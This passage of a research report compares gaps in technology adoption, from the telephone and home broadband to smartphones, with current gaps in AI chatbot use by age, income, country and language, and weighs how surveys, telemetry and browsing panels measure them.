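| Smartphone, US adults | before 2011 | 2013 | by 2024 | 62 → 18 | 37 → 18 | 17 → 5 |
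| Online banking, EU, aged 16–74 | before 2010 | about 2017 | not yet (about 70% in 2025) | 17 now | no figure | 81 now |

Most of the gaps are between the youngest and oldest adults, the lowest and highest income brackets, and suburbs and rural areas. The telephone's regional gap is between Northern and Southern farms in 1930, and between Iowa and Mississippi in 2024. The banking gaps cover only internet users, and the regional one is between Denmark and Romania. The two dates marked "about" are estimates from logistic curves drawn between surveys.

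Data on the early years of adoption are mostly missing, and only Pew Research Center's broadband series starts near zero. The FCC's telephone figures by income start in 1997, when 94 percent of homes already had a telephone, so the widest income gap was probably much larger than 13 points.

The telephone took about 25 years to go from half of homes to nine in ten. Internet use made the same climb in 19 years and smartphones in 11 at most. Home broadband went from 10 to 50 percent in only five years. It then took six more to reach 70 percent and has gained only eight points since 2013, so its early speed did not predict how far it would spread.

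Once nearly everyone uses a technology, the gaps between groups have to be small. Suppose a late group makes up a fifth of the population. If 97 percent of all people use the technology, then at least 85 percent of the late group must use it, even if every non-user is in that group, so the gap cannot exceed 15 points. If 91 percent use it, the gap can be as wide as 45 points, and at 78 percent it is possible that no one in the late group uses it. This arithmetic does not explain why some technologies reach the last groups and others don't.

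### New members or new users?

Age gaps can close through cohort replacement, without any older person taking up the technology. Internet use among Americans aged 65 and over rose from 14 percent in 2000 to 89 percent in 2026, but the two figures describe almost entirely different people. The youngest members of the 2026 group were 39 in 2000, and any surviving members of the 2000 group are now at least 91.

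In 2000, 61 percent of people aged 30 to 49 and 46 percent of people aged 50 to 64 were online. So about half of today's older Americans already used the internet that year, which accounts for roughly half of the 75-point rise. Most of the others went online before they turned 65. People now aged 65 to 79 were 50 to 64 in 2011, when 77 percent of that age group used the internet.

Smartphones spread quite differently among older people. The table gives estimates of how many of today's older Americans already used each technology in 2011, assuming that a quarter of them are now 80 or over.

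| Americans aged 65 and over | Rate in 2011 | Rate in 2011 among people who are 65 and over now | Rate in 2026 | Rise from new members | Rise from later take-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 46% | 69% | 89% | 23 points | 20 points |
| Smartphone | 11% | 21% | 79% | 10 points | 58 points |

Generational replacement accounts for more than half of the rise in internet use since 2011 but only about a seventh of the rise in smartphone ownership. Few people in their fifties had a smartphone in 2011, so most of today's older owners got their first one in middle age or later. Replacement happens at a fixed pace, so when a technology spreads within a decade, its age gap can close only if older people take it up themselves.

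These estimates are rough. Pew changed its survey method in 2023, which probably raised its figure for older people's internet use and would therefore exaggerate later take-up. Richer and better-educated people also tend to live longer, so those who have survived to 80 were probably more likely to have been online in 2011 than others their age. Correcting for either of these problems would increase the share of the internet's rise that comes from replacement.

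A survey taken at one moment cannot separate the effect of being born earlier from the effect of growing old. *Understanding digital engagement in later life* (Matthews and Nazroo, 2015) found that more than 90 percent of English men aged 50 to 54 used the internet at least once a week, but only just over a third did by age 80. The 80-year-olds who did not may never have started, or they may have stopped. A better method is to survey the same people repeatedly, as *Digital inclusion in later life* (Matthews, Nazroo and Marshall, 2018) did with older people in England between 2002 and 2012.

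Some older people cut back on their internet use. In a survey early in the pandemic, Age UK (2021) found that 24 percent of people aged 75 and over in England were using the internet more than before, while 9 percent were using it less. Lancaster University's *New findings shed new light on ageing and the ‘digital divide’* describes the work of researchers who call for more respect for older people's decisions about when to disengage from technology. If many people give up the internet in their eighties, for instance because of poor eyesight or failing memory, generational replacement will never quite close the age gap, however many of today's 50-year-olds are online.

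Generational replacement also narrows income gaps a little, because many people who have never used the internet are both old and poor. It cannot close a gap when young people on low incomes also lack the technology, as many lack home broadband.

### Price and running cost

Price best explains the gaps between rich and poor. The income gap in telephone service narrowed most while wireless service was getting cheaper. The income gap in home broadband has lasted even though older people now subscribe nearly as often as the young, so age has little to do with what keeps poor households from subscribing.

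Running costs seem to matter more than the purchase price. Among Americans in the lowest income bracket, 80 percent own a smartphone and 57 percent have home broadband. People can buy a smartphone second-hand and use it with prepaid credit, while broadband requires a fixed address and monthly payments. The farm families who gave up their telephones between the wars also faced a regular cost.

Something other than price probably keeps some poor households offline. According to the FCC, 98.2 percent of households with incomes up to 135 percent of the poverty line had a telephone in 2024, but only 88.1 percent had any kind of internet access, up from 66.6 percent in 2016. A household that can pay for a phone can often pay a little more for data.

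Price does not explain age gaps. In 2011, young people with household incomes under $30,000 were about ten times as likely to own a smartphone as older people with the same incomes. Price also does not explain differences between countries in online banking, which costs almost nothing for someone who already has a phone and a connection. Danes and Romanians who are online face much the same price, but their rates of online banking differ by 81 percentage points.

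### Infrastructure

Infrastructure explains gaps between regions early in a technology's life. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) note in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that electricity took more than 30 years to spread from cities to farm households. Southern farms had few telephone lines and gained the most when government loans paid for more lines. The South still lagged in 1984, when the telephone rate was 82.4 percent in Mississippi and 96.2 percent in Iowa. By 2024 the rates were 94.7 and 99.2 percent, and most other Southern states were above 96 percent.

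Infrastructure explains much less in Africa, because mobile internet use has grown far more slowly than network coverage, and most people with coverage still do not use mobile internet.

Some regional gaps reopen each time engineers improve a network. At the end of 2024, Montana had 92 fixed internet connections with download speeds of at least 10 megabits per second for every 100 households, and New Jersey had 97. At 100 megabits per second, Montana had 43 and New Jersey 89. The FCC calls these ratios a loose estimate of the share of homes connected, since some homes have more than one line, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Someone who counted only whether people had a connection would conclude that Montana had caught up.

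### Skill and usefulness

Lack of skill is a common reason older people stay offline. Age UK found in 2021 that lack of digital skills was the most common barrier among people aged 52 and over who wanted to use the internet more. The research that Lancaster University describes also concluded that lifelong training would do more than better access to close the age gap.

But skill cannot be the main reason for most of the other gaps. Anyone can learn to use a telephone in a minute, yet about a quarter of American households on food stamps had none in 1993. Skill also doesn't explain why young Europeans, who should be the most able to bank online, do so less often than people aged 25 to 64.

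Usefulness explains the young Europeans better, since many of them have little money to manage. It also explains why American farmers, who need a telephone for business, were ahead of other households by 1993, and it may explain part of the age gap. Older people in the Lancaster study most often said they did not use the internet more because they saw no reason to. Only 15 percent of over-75s in Age UK's survey wanted to use it more.

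Usefulness can explain any gap after the fact, because if a group does not use a technology, one can always say the group has no use for it. The claim needs separate evidence, such as what people say or what they do when the price falls. For home broadband, the evidence is against this explanation. The lower-income American parents who expected trouble with their children's remote lessons in 2020 had a clear use for a better connection or a computer.

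Survey answers are also hard to interpret. Someone who has never used the internet may say they see no reason to because they don't know what it offers, or because that is less embarrassing than admitting they can't use it. This makes it hard to separate skill from perceived usefulness in a survey, and a training course might change both.

### Needing another technology first

Some technologies work only for people who already have another one. Anyone with a line could use a landline telephone, but online banking requires an internet connection, a device and usually a bank account. If 90 percent of a group meets each of three such requirements, and meeting one doesn't make meeting another more likely, about 73 percent meets all three, so modest gaps can combine into a larger one.

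Not using the internet explains about a third of the shortfall in online banking among older people in England. Of every 39 who do not bank online, 13 never go online. The other 26 use the internet but do not bank on it, perhaps because they lack trust or confidence. Lack of internet access cannot explain the gap between Denmark and Romania, because the figures for both countries leave out people without access.

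Smartphones may have spread so quickly because they depend on fewer other things than home computers did. A buyer needs a mobile signal and a way to charge the battery, and by 2011 most Americans already had a mobile phone. According to Appel and colleagues, the first mass-market personal computer went on sale in 1981, and most American homes did not have a computer until 20 years later. Households then had to connect those computers to the internet, often through their telephone line.

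### Public policy

The evidence for public policy is strongest where it paid for new lines, as it did on Southern farms in the 1950s. There is only weak evidence that discounts for poor households made much difference to telephone ownership. The federal Lifeline discount has not been a good test of whether discounts increase home broadband use, because nearly all the households that receive it use it for wireless service.

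Government policy was not always necessary to close a gap. Smartphones reached nine in ten American adults without any programme on the scale of the rural telephone loans, although cheap credit and competition between mobile companies probably helped. Policy may matter most for the last few percent of people, whom companies have little reason to serve. We cannot tell from the FCC's figures whether it does, because wages, prices and subsidies all changed together.

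### Taking away the alternative

A final explanation is that people switch when the old way of doing something disappears. Banks seem to count on this when they close branches. The pandemic was a severe test of this explanation, because for some months people could not easily shop, visit a doctor or see their families in person.

People who were already close to being online responded most. Age UK found that 39 percent of people aged 52 and over in England were using the internet more, but these were mainly people who already used it regularly. There was little sign that people who had been offline had started, and 42 percent of people aged 75 and over still did not use the internet. The survey covered only the first few months, so it would have missed anyone who started later.

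American figures show a similar pattern over a longer period. Between 2019 and 2021, about two thirds of offline people aged 50 to 64 went online. Among people aged 65 and over, the share online rose by two percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

Removing the older alternative to a technology can raise adoption and widen a gap at the same time, because the people who find the new technology hardest are the least likely to switch. Removing the alternative explains some of the growth in online banking among people who could already have banked online. The telephone and the smartphone became popular while older alternatives were still available, so removal does not explain their spread.

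### Between countries: earlier arrival, unequal use

Economists have found that the time a technology takes to reach poor countries has fallen sharply over two centuries, but that poor countries use newer technologies much less intensively than rich ones, and that this gap in use has grown.

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 major technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended this work to 25 technologies, from the mule spindle of 1779 to the internet, in up to 139 countries. It measured how much of a technology a country used, such as the number of computers or tonnes of steel, rather than the share of people who had it, so it needed a curve other than the logistic one. The presence of a technology in a country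 does not show how intensively people there use it (Comin and Mestieri, *Technology Diffusion*, 2014 handbook chapter).

Leaving out the terms for national income, their curve is:

ln x = a + b·t + c·ln(t − τ − D)

Here x is the amount of the technology in use in year t, τ is the year of its invention, and D is the adoption lag, the number of years between the invention and its arrival in the country. The number a sets the height of the curve. A larger D moves the curve to the right, and a smaller a moves it down.

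The method finds D from the curve's shape. The last term, ln(t − τ − D), rises by 0.69 between 5 and 10 years after arrival, but by only 0.10 between 50 and 55 years. If a country's curve is still bending sharply, the technology must have arrived recently. The economists first estimated b and c from the United States, Britain and France, which have the longest records, and used the same values for every other country, leaving only D and a to estimate for each one. They then corrected a for the lag and compared it with the average of 17 Western countries, a group that includes Japan, to get what they call the intensity of use.

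The average adoption lag was 130 years for spindles, 49 for the telephone, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet. Comin and Mestieri's trend lines imply that a technology invented in 1820 reached non-Western countries about 42 years later than Western ones, and one invented in 1983 only about three years later. Over the same period, intensity of use in non-Western countries fell from about 55 percent of the Western level to about 24 percent.

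The headline figure for intensity, 47 percent, includes the Western countries in the average. Without them, the same data give about 36 percent. The method rescales the height of the curve to measure productivity, so neither figure means that poor countries have 36 or 47 telephones for every hundred in the West.

Comin and Mestieri had already allowed for the fact that richer countries buy more of everything. When they also let demand for technology grow faster than income, intensity still diverged, by 0.44 percent a year instead of 0.50. So low income alone does not seem to account for the gap. They do not try to establish what does, but they mention taxes, interest groups that obstruct a technology, lack of credit, and the need for other things, such as roads for cars.

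The method can be criticized for assuming that every country's curve bends in the same way. When Comin and Mestieri dropped that assumption, they could not reject a common shape in 94 percent of cases, and both trends remained. They also discarded about a third of their estimates as implausible or imprecise, many because the records began too late to show the bend. The results for intensity are noisy, and the year of invention explains only 11 percent of the variation among non-Western countries. The decline could also have been a single drop around 1860, although a steady trend fitted slightly better.

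An earlier study seems to contradict them, but it measures something different. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that countries' use of a typical technology had converged by about 4 percent a year. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. The earlier study follows a single technology through time, and late countries gain on early ones as their adoption curves mature. The later study compares the remaining gaps between countries across technologies. Use can converge within every technology while newer technologies settle at wider gaps than older ones did.

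The most recent objection is that gaps in intensity of use have stopped widening. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) repeated the analysis with 31 technologies. For technologies invented before 1990, intensity of use in developing countries fell further behind that in advanced economies, by 0.29 percent a year. For those invented later, it caught up by 1.22 percent a year, and for 4G mobile networks it was 35 percent higher than in advanced economies.

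The later technologies in that comparison are only 2G, 3G and 4G, and Fink and colleagues measured all three by the number of people who live within reach of a signal, which is a poor measure of use. By that measure, 91 percent of Africans had mobile broadband in 2024, but only 27 percent used mobile internet. The samples are also small, since usable estimates were available for only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data. For personal computers, which the data count in machines, average intensity was still half that of advanced economies.

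## Who uses AI assistants now, and for what?

Half of American adults use AI chatbots, while fewer than a fifth of working-age people worldwide use any generative AI (software that writes text or makes images on request). Use differs more by age than by income, education or gender. Estimates of how wide each gap is, and whether it is growing, depend on how researchers measure use. For example, a survey and Microsoft's product-use records give adoption rates for working-age Americans that differ by a factor of almost two.

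### Age, work and education

The fullest American figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. It defines users as people who say they ever use chatbots like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot.

| Share of US adults | All | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had ever used a chatbot, 2024 | 33% | 55% | 41% | 25% | 12% |
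| Ever use chatbots, 2026 | 49% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Use chatbots daily, 2026 | 24% | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| Read AI summaries in search results, 2026 | 60% | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |

People in their thirties and forties have almost caught up with those under 30 in chatbot use, and they are at least as likely to use one every day. Use falls steeply after 50. Only 70 percent of people aged 65 and over have heard even a little about chatbots.

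Under-30s use chatbots the most, but enthusiasm for AI does not explain why. Among them, 48 percent expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 35 percent of people aged 65 and over. Older people are more often unsure.

Chatbot use in the United States is similar across racial groups, except that it is much higher among Asian adults. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans 50 and older don’t use chatbots* (2026) reports use at 46 percent among white adults, 49 percent among Black and Hispanic adults, and 70 percent among Asian adults, though the last figure covers only English speakers. Black and Hispanic Americans are younger on average than white Americans, so white adults could be more likely to use chatbots than Black and Hispanic adults of the same age.

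Across the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, 68 percent of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14 percent of those aged 55 to 74 (Gibson 2026, *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*). The OECD reports an age gap of 53.6 percentage points, gaps of about 21 points each by education and by income, and a gap of 4.2 points between men and women. The average for everyone was 37 percent, so the gender gap implies rates of roughly 39 percent for one sex and 35 percent for the other.

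These gaps are not quite comparable. The gender comparison covers the whole population, while the age comparison covers only the youngest and oldest groups, leaving out everyone aged 25 to 54. If the OECD had compared people under 45 with people over 45, the age gap would have been much smaller, though probably still the largest.

Part of the age gap is a difference between people who study or work and people who have stopped. Three quarters of students used generative AI in 2025, compared with 41.1 percent of people with jobs and 12.5 percent of retired and other inactive people. But 36.7 percent of unemployed people also used it, so having a job cannot be the main explanation for the gap. Unemployed people are mostly younger than retired people, and some of them presumably use AI to write job applications.

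Lack of internet access cannot explain the low use among older people either. According to Gibson, 87 percent of people aged 55 to 74 in OECD countries used the internet in 2025, so even among those online only about one in six used generative AI. In this age group, 43 percent saw no need for AI, 12 percent cited a lack of skills, and 9 percent did not know enough about it. As with the internet, some of those who see no need for AI may not know what it does.

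In Eurostat's 2025 survey, 32.7 percent of people in the EU aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to BCCCI's *32.7% of EU people used generative AI tools in 2025*. Rates ranged from 17.8 percent in Romania to 48.4 percent in Denmark. Across the EU, 25.1 percent of people used it for personal purposes, 15.1 percent for work and 9.4 percent for formal education. These shares add up to 49.6 percent, well above the 32.7 percent who used it at all, so many people used it for more than one purpose.

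### Richer and poorer countries

Microsoft's country-by-country estimates cover much more of the world than these surveys do. According to its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), an estimated 27.5 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in what it calls the Global North (mostly rich countries) used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 15.4 percent in the Global South (mostly poorer countries).

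IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the next quarter's rates as 28.8 percent in the North, 16.2 percent in the South and 18.8 percent worldwide. These figures imply that the South already has about two thirds of all users despite its lower rate of use, because about four fifths of the world's working-age people live there.

Income explains only some of the differences between countries. The United Arab Emirates had the highest rate of use in the first quarter, at 70.1 percent, and Singapore was at 64.3 percent in the second. The United States ranked 21st, at 33.0 percent. Ireland, France and Norway were close to 50 percent.

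The ranking that places the United States well behind France is doubtful. Pew found that 49 percent of American adults used chatbots in early 2026, slightly above the rate Eurostat found in 2025 in Denmark, the EU's leading country. The surveys asked different questions in different years, so they don't prove that the United States is ahead.

### How researchers count AI users

Surveys count the people who say they use AI. They can reach people of any age, using any device or assistant, but they depend on people remembering their use and reporting it honestly. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that some people underreport their AI use because they think it looks bad. Others may not realise that a tool they use is AI.

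Before 2026, Pew asked people who had heard at least a little about chatbots whether they had "ever used" one. In 2026, it reported the share who "ever use" one. The old question counted people who had stopped using chatbots, so use has probably grown faster than the table suggests.

Microsoft estimates AI use from **telemetry**, the records that software sends back to its maker. It adjusts anonymised records from its own products for each country's mix of devices and operating systems, internet access and population. This gives figures based on a single definition, even for countries where nobody has run a survey. But the company can observe only part of what people do and has to estimate the rest.

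The estimated part is largest where most people go online by phone. In one imaginary country, 80 percent of people online use a computer and 20 percent have only a phone. In another, these shares are reversed. In both, 40 percent of computer users use AI. If phone-only people use AI at half the rate of computer users, the national rates are 36 and 24 percent, a gap of 12 points. If they use it at a quarter of the rate of computer users, the national rates are 34 and 16 percent, a gap of 18 points. The records from computers would look the same in either case. Since poorer countries rely more on phones, the adjustment for phones could greatly affect Microsoft's gap between North and South.

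Microsoft's estimate for the United States is probably too low. It put use among Americans aged 15 to 64 at 31.3 percent. Pew's results for the same quarter imply that about 56 percent of adults under 65 use chatbots, since people aged 65 and over are a little under a quarter of American adults. Pew's figure covers anyone who ever uses chatbots, not just those who did so within the three months, but this can't explain the whole difference. By Pew's figures, about 28 percent of adults under 65 use a chatbot every day. If Microsoft's figure were also right, almost everyone who used AI during the quarter would be a daily user, which is hard to believe. Microsoft's estimates for other countries may also be too low, by an unknown amount.

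**Browsing panels** record what people do on their own computers. Blank and colleagues used one run by Comscore, a media measurement company. Comscore gives households incentives, such as free software, to install a program that logs every website they visit. The data cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. Because the panel was already running when ChatGPT was released, the researchers could see what each household did online before and after it first used the chatbot.

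By the end of 2024, 16.3 percent of households in the panel had opened ChatGPT at least once on a home computer. Surveys found much higher use. In an August and November 2024 survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, which Blank and colleagues use for comparison, 33.7 percent of respondents had used generative AI outside work. A lower figure is to be expected from the panel because it leaves out phones, work computers and other assistants.

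These omissions don't affect all groups equally. Households needed a home computer to join the panel, which excludes people who have only a phone, many of whom are poor. Young people are probably more likely than older people to use ChatGPT through its phone app, so the panel may understate their lead. It also records the age of the head of the household, even when someone else is using the computer. The panel had too many households with low or very high incomes, and more than twice the correct share headed by someone aged 45 to 54. The researchers weighted the results to match the Census Bureau's figures for age and income, but weighting cannot add people who were never eligible.

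Web traffic estimates count visits, not people, so one person who opens ChatGPT ten times counts as much as ten people who open it once. They also leave out visits through an app. According to a study that Daepp and Slaughter cite, low-income countries accounted for less than 1 percent of visits to generative AI websites in March 2024. Because that share depends partly on how often each person visits, it would be low even if many people there had tried a chatbot once.

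Companies that run assistants can study their conversation logs, which show what people ask for more directly than any other source. But each company's logs cover only its own customers. In Pew's survey, 44 percent of American adults use ChatGPT, 24 percent use Gemini, 17 percent use Copilot and 6 percent use Claude. Claude's users are also unusually young, with 10 percent of adults under 30 using it, compared with 1 percent of those aged 65 and over. Copilot is most popular among people aged 30 to 49, probably because many of them have it in their office software at work.

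### Are the gaps growing?

The table compares gaps at two dates, using the measures from the start of the report. Each pair of rates lists the leading group first.

| Gap | Rates | Points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults under 30 and 65 or over (Pew Research Center), 2024 | 55% and 12% | 43 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| The same, February 2026 | 66% and 23% | 43 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Global North and South (Microsoft), late 2025 | 24.7% and 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.8 | 0.69 |
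| The same (IT之家), second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% and 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.8 | 0.74 |
| ChatGPT on US home computers, high and low income (Blank and colleagues), late 2023 | 12.0% and 7.1% | 4.9 | 1.7 | 0.58 |
| The same, late 2024 | 20.3% and 13.3% | 7.0 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT on US home computers, young and old (Blank and colleagues), late 2023 | 14.1% and 6.3% | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.89 |
| The same, late 2024 | 24.1% and 10.6% | 13.5 | 2.3 | 0.99 |

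In Pew's surveys, the gap in use between Americans under 30 and those 65 and over stayed at 43 percentage points, while the ratio between their rates of use fell by more than a third. The log-odds gap also narrowed, but mainly because growth among under-30s slowed. Between people aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over, the log-odds gap stayed at around 1.6 or 1.7, and the percentage-point gap widened from 29 to 38. These trends are less certain because the question wording changed between surveys, which might have affected some age groups more than others.

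Microsoft describes a growing divide between North and South, and its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reports that use was growing nearly twice as fast in the North. In the first half of 2026 the North gained 4.1 points and the South 2.1, again about twice as much. Relative to their starting points, though, the North's adoption rate grew by 17 percent and the South's by 15 percent. The log-odds gap widened only slightly, and it hardly moved in the second quarter. The late-2025 figure covers six months, while the 2026 figures cover three months each. If Microsoft counts anyone who used AI at any time in the period, the longer period would include more occasional users, and growth since then would be larger than these figures show.

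Blank and colleagues describe the American gaps in use by income and age as widening. The age gap did widen on every measure, though the ratio barely changed. The income gap grew in percentage points, but low-income households increased their use proportionately faster, and the log-odds gap fell. Use also does not rise steadily with income. The lowest-income households use ChatGPT more than the pattern would predict, probably because many are headed by students and recent graduates.

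One possible reason for the income gap is that richer households have more use for a chatbot. To test whether usefulness predicts adoption, the researchers had an AI model judge which activities on each website ChatGPT could help with. They then calculated the share of each household's browsing time in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, that went to sites where it could help with most activities, such as Wikipedia, study sites and job boards. Among the third of households with the largest share, 20 percent had used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, compared with 12 percent of the third with the smallest.

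Usefulness in this sense predicts who adopts but explains little of the income gap. The average score was 11.2 percent for high-income households and 10.0 percent for low-income ones. The researchers estimate that a difference of a whole standard deviation, far larger than this one, raises the chance of having used ChatGPT by only 2.5 percentage points. The gap in use between high- and low-income households was 7 points. Other factors must account for most of it, such as contact with AI at work, confidence, or knowing other people who use it.

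### AI inside search and office software

Many people now come across generative AI without opening an assistant. Search engines put AI-written summaries above their results, and office programs offer to draft emails or summarize documents. People can read the search summaries without asking for them, learning a new tool or creating an account.

The age gap is smaller if people who read AI search summaries count as users. In Pew's survey, 60 percent of American adults read these summaries, more than use chatbots. Among people aged 65 and over, 38 percent read them and 23 percent use chatbots, so at least 15 percent read AI-written text but do not use a chatbot. The log-odds gap between people under 30 and those aged 65 and over is 1.4 for summaries and 1.9 for chatbots. Another 14 percent of the older group were not sure whether they read AI summaries, so the true share of readers could be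 higher.

A survey question about "generative AI" may count some of these readers and miss others, depending on how they understand the term. CX Network's *Generative AI used by more than one third of people across OECD* notes that the OECD has no data on which tools people used. Two countries could therefore report the same adoption rate even if people in one mostly talk to chatbots and people in the other mostly accept suggestions from their email program.

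### How often, and for what?

Gaps in frequent use are narrower than gaps in any use in percentage points, but wider as ratios. In Pew's survey, under-30s were 2.9 times as likely as people aged 65 and over to use chatbots at all, and 4.4 times as likely to use them daily. Just under half of chatbot users under 30 used them daily, compared with about three in ten of those aged 65 and over.

Older and younger users also use chatbots for different purposes. The last two columns are calculated by dividing the share of each age group that uses chatbots for a given purpose by the share that uses them at all.

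| Purpose | All aged 18–29 | All aged 65 and over | Users aged 18–29 | Users aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for information | 54% | 20% | 82% | 87% |
| Medical advice | 27% | 11% | 41% | 48% |
| News | 15% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Diet and fitness | 30% | 7% | 45% | 30% |
| Fun or entertainment | 33% | 7% | 50% | 30% |
| Making or editing images or videos | 34% | 5% | 52% | 22% |
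| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 2% | 30% | 9% |

Older chatbot users ask for information and medical advice about as often as younger users do, and perhaps use chatbots more for news. They rarely use chatbots to make images or for emotional support. The figures for older users are rough because they come from only a few hundred people and from rounded percentages, but the differences in the bottom rows are too large to be rounding errors.

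Nearly half of chatbot users under 30 say they are extremely or very confident in using chatbots, compared with about a quarter of users aged 65 and over. These self-ratings may not match how well people actually use them.

Work is the other main use. Among people with jobs, 41 percent of under-30s and 18 percent of those aged 65 and over use chatbots for work, a ratio of 2.3. That is a smaller gap than in chatbot use generally, which fits a prediction quoted by CX Network that older workers will come across these tools through their jobs. Use outside work is more common than use at work. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's 2024 survey, 26.4 percent of people with jobs had used generative AI at work, while 33.7 percent of all respondents had used it outside work. OpenAI has reported that 69 percent of messages in the consumer version of ChatGPT were unrelated to work.

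People who use ChatGPT privately mostly open it while studying, looking for jobs or researching something, and less often while browsing for fun. Blank and colleagues found this by comparing the websites people visited in the half hour around each ChatGPT visit with the browsing of similar households that never used it.

The researchers also concluded that using ChatGPT leaves households with more free time. Because a change such as losing a job could lead people both to take up ChatGPT and to browse differently, the researchers used only the part of adoption they could predict from each household's 2021 browsing. They estimated that ChatGPT left time on productive sites unchanged and raised time on leisure sites by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times what it would otherwise have been. Using a model of how people divide their time, they inferred from these estimates that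 ChatGPT made productive online tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient.

An effect that large is hard to believe, because ChatGPT took up only 0.4 percent of all browsing time at the end of 2024, or about 2.5 percent among households that had ever used it. The effect may also have another explanation. The households with the highest scores in 2021 spent a lot of time on study sites, when many pupils were learning from home. Some of those pupils would have left school by 2024 and had more time for entertainment, with or without ChatGPT. The researchers controlled for age, income, region and the broad mix of sites each household visited, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. The finding that people use ChatGPT mostly for study and errands rests on simpler evidence than the estimate of how much time it saves.

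### Schooling, leisure and language

What people use AI for varies with national income. Daepp and Slaughter studied conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from April to September 2024. They sampled up to 250 users per country and up to 20 conversations per user, for a total of 686,722 conversations from 54,841 users in 227 countries and territories. An AI model summarised what each user's conversations revealed about them, then used that summary to help label each conversation as schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care or leisure.

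Sorting conversations this way is imprecise. Two human reviewers who labelled the same test conversations agreed on 69.8 percent of them, and the AI agreed with one of the reviewers on 73.8 percent. The AI did about as well as a second person would have, but many conversations could reasonably go into more than one category.

In two thirds of countries, most users used Copilot mainly for schooling, and this use tended to be more common in poorer countries. The rank correlation between schooling use and national income per person was −0.64, where −1 would mean that schooling use always fell as income rose. The correlation was −0.38 for paid work and +0.69 for leisure. Among people who used Copilot for schooling, 57.8 percent devoted most of their conversations to it, while 31.4 percent of leisure users had mostly leisure conversations.

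Researchers found the opposite for the internet, which disadvantaged people used more for entertainment. The pattern could benefit poorer countries if chatbots help students learn, but Daepp and Slaughter offer two other explanations. Students may be the first to adopt AI everywhere, and poor countries may be at an earlier stage, when students still make up most users. Or people in rich countries may use paid assistants for their jobs, which would leave schooling and leisure overrepresented in the use of a free one.

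The OECD found that three quarters of students use generative AI, far more than people in work, which supports the idea that students adopt it first. If so, schoolwork's share of AI use in poor countries will fall as more adults take it up, and the pattern is a feature of early adoption. The subscription explanation fits the results less well. It could explain why people in rich countries did less paid work on Copilot, but not why they used it less for school, unless students there were also paying for assistants.

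Language is another barrier. Copilot's users in Asia and Africa wrote in English more often than the number of English speakers there would predict, while users in Europe and the Americas did so less often than predicted. Daepp and Slaughter compared how often people used each language with the average score of 15 AI models on MMLU-ProX, a test of knowledge and reasoning translated into many languages. If the average score in a language was below about 65 percent, people used it less than a hundredth as often as English, even if it was as widely spoken as Arabic. Above 65 percent, use increased with the score.

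| Region | Languages tested | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Americas and Europe | 12 | 64.6% |
| Asia and Oceania | 12 | 58.1% |
| Africa | 5 | 41.3% |

The link between test scores and use does not prove that better models would bring in more users. AI models do best in languages with a lot of text online, and speakers of those languages are also more likely to have internet access and money. Another Microsoft study tried to separate these influences by adjusting for demographics, income and internet access. It found adoption 20 percent lower than expected in countries whose main language has little text online.

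Use of AI assistants grew faster in Asia in early 2026, most of all in South Korea, Thailand and Japan, and Microsoft attributes part of this to models' better performance in Asian languages. In the second quarter, use rose from 37.1 to 40.6 percent in South Korea and from 22.5 to 24.7 percent in Japan. The explanation is plausible but untested, because Microsoft sells AI products in these countries and did not compare them with similar countries where models had not improved in the local language. Models have improved a great deal in many languages since 2024, and Copilot's users may now write in English less often than they did then.

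### Payment and delegation

People who pay for an assistant usually get stronger models and higher usage limits than people who use a free one, but both groups count as users in adoption rates. A monthly subscription at American prices is a much larger share of income in poor countries. Subscriptions could therefore create a gap in quality among users, as home broadband did among internet users.

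People also differ in whether they delegate a whole task to an assistant or collaborate with it, going back and forth to learn or to improve a draft. In Anthropic's 2025 index of Claude conversations, by Appel and colleagues, the share in which users delegated a complete task rose from 27 to 39 percent in eight months. People in countries with less Claude use per person tended to delegate more and collaborate less, even after allowing for differences in the tasks they brought.

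That pattern may not hold for AI users in general. Claude's customers are a small group and use it most commonly for programming, where people can often hand over a whole task because a program either runs or fails. The few Claude users in a country with low use are likely to be unusual, perhaps software developers working for foreign clients. The index also cannot measure whether people who delegate a task check the result, since much of that checking happens outside the conversation.

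Delegation is becoming more common as companies sell AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own instead of answering one question at a time. In a study of agents from the search company Perplexity, cited by Daepp and Slaughter, the early users came disproportionately from knowledge-intensive occupations. A survey that measured only whether people ever use a chatbot would not show their lead in using agents.

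## Are the gaps in AI use smaller than the internet's were at the same stage?

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, roughly the share that used the internet in 2000. The income gap in chatbot use is about half as wide as the gap in internet use was then, and the gap between white and Black adults has disappeared. The age gap looks narrower too, but changes in survey methods may explain much of the difference. In Europe, the education gap is smaller for generative AI than it was for the internet in most of the countries where a comparison is possible.

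### Counting from launch

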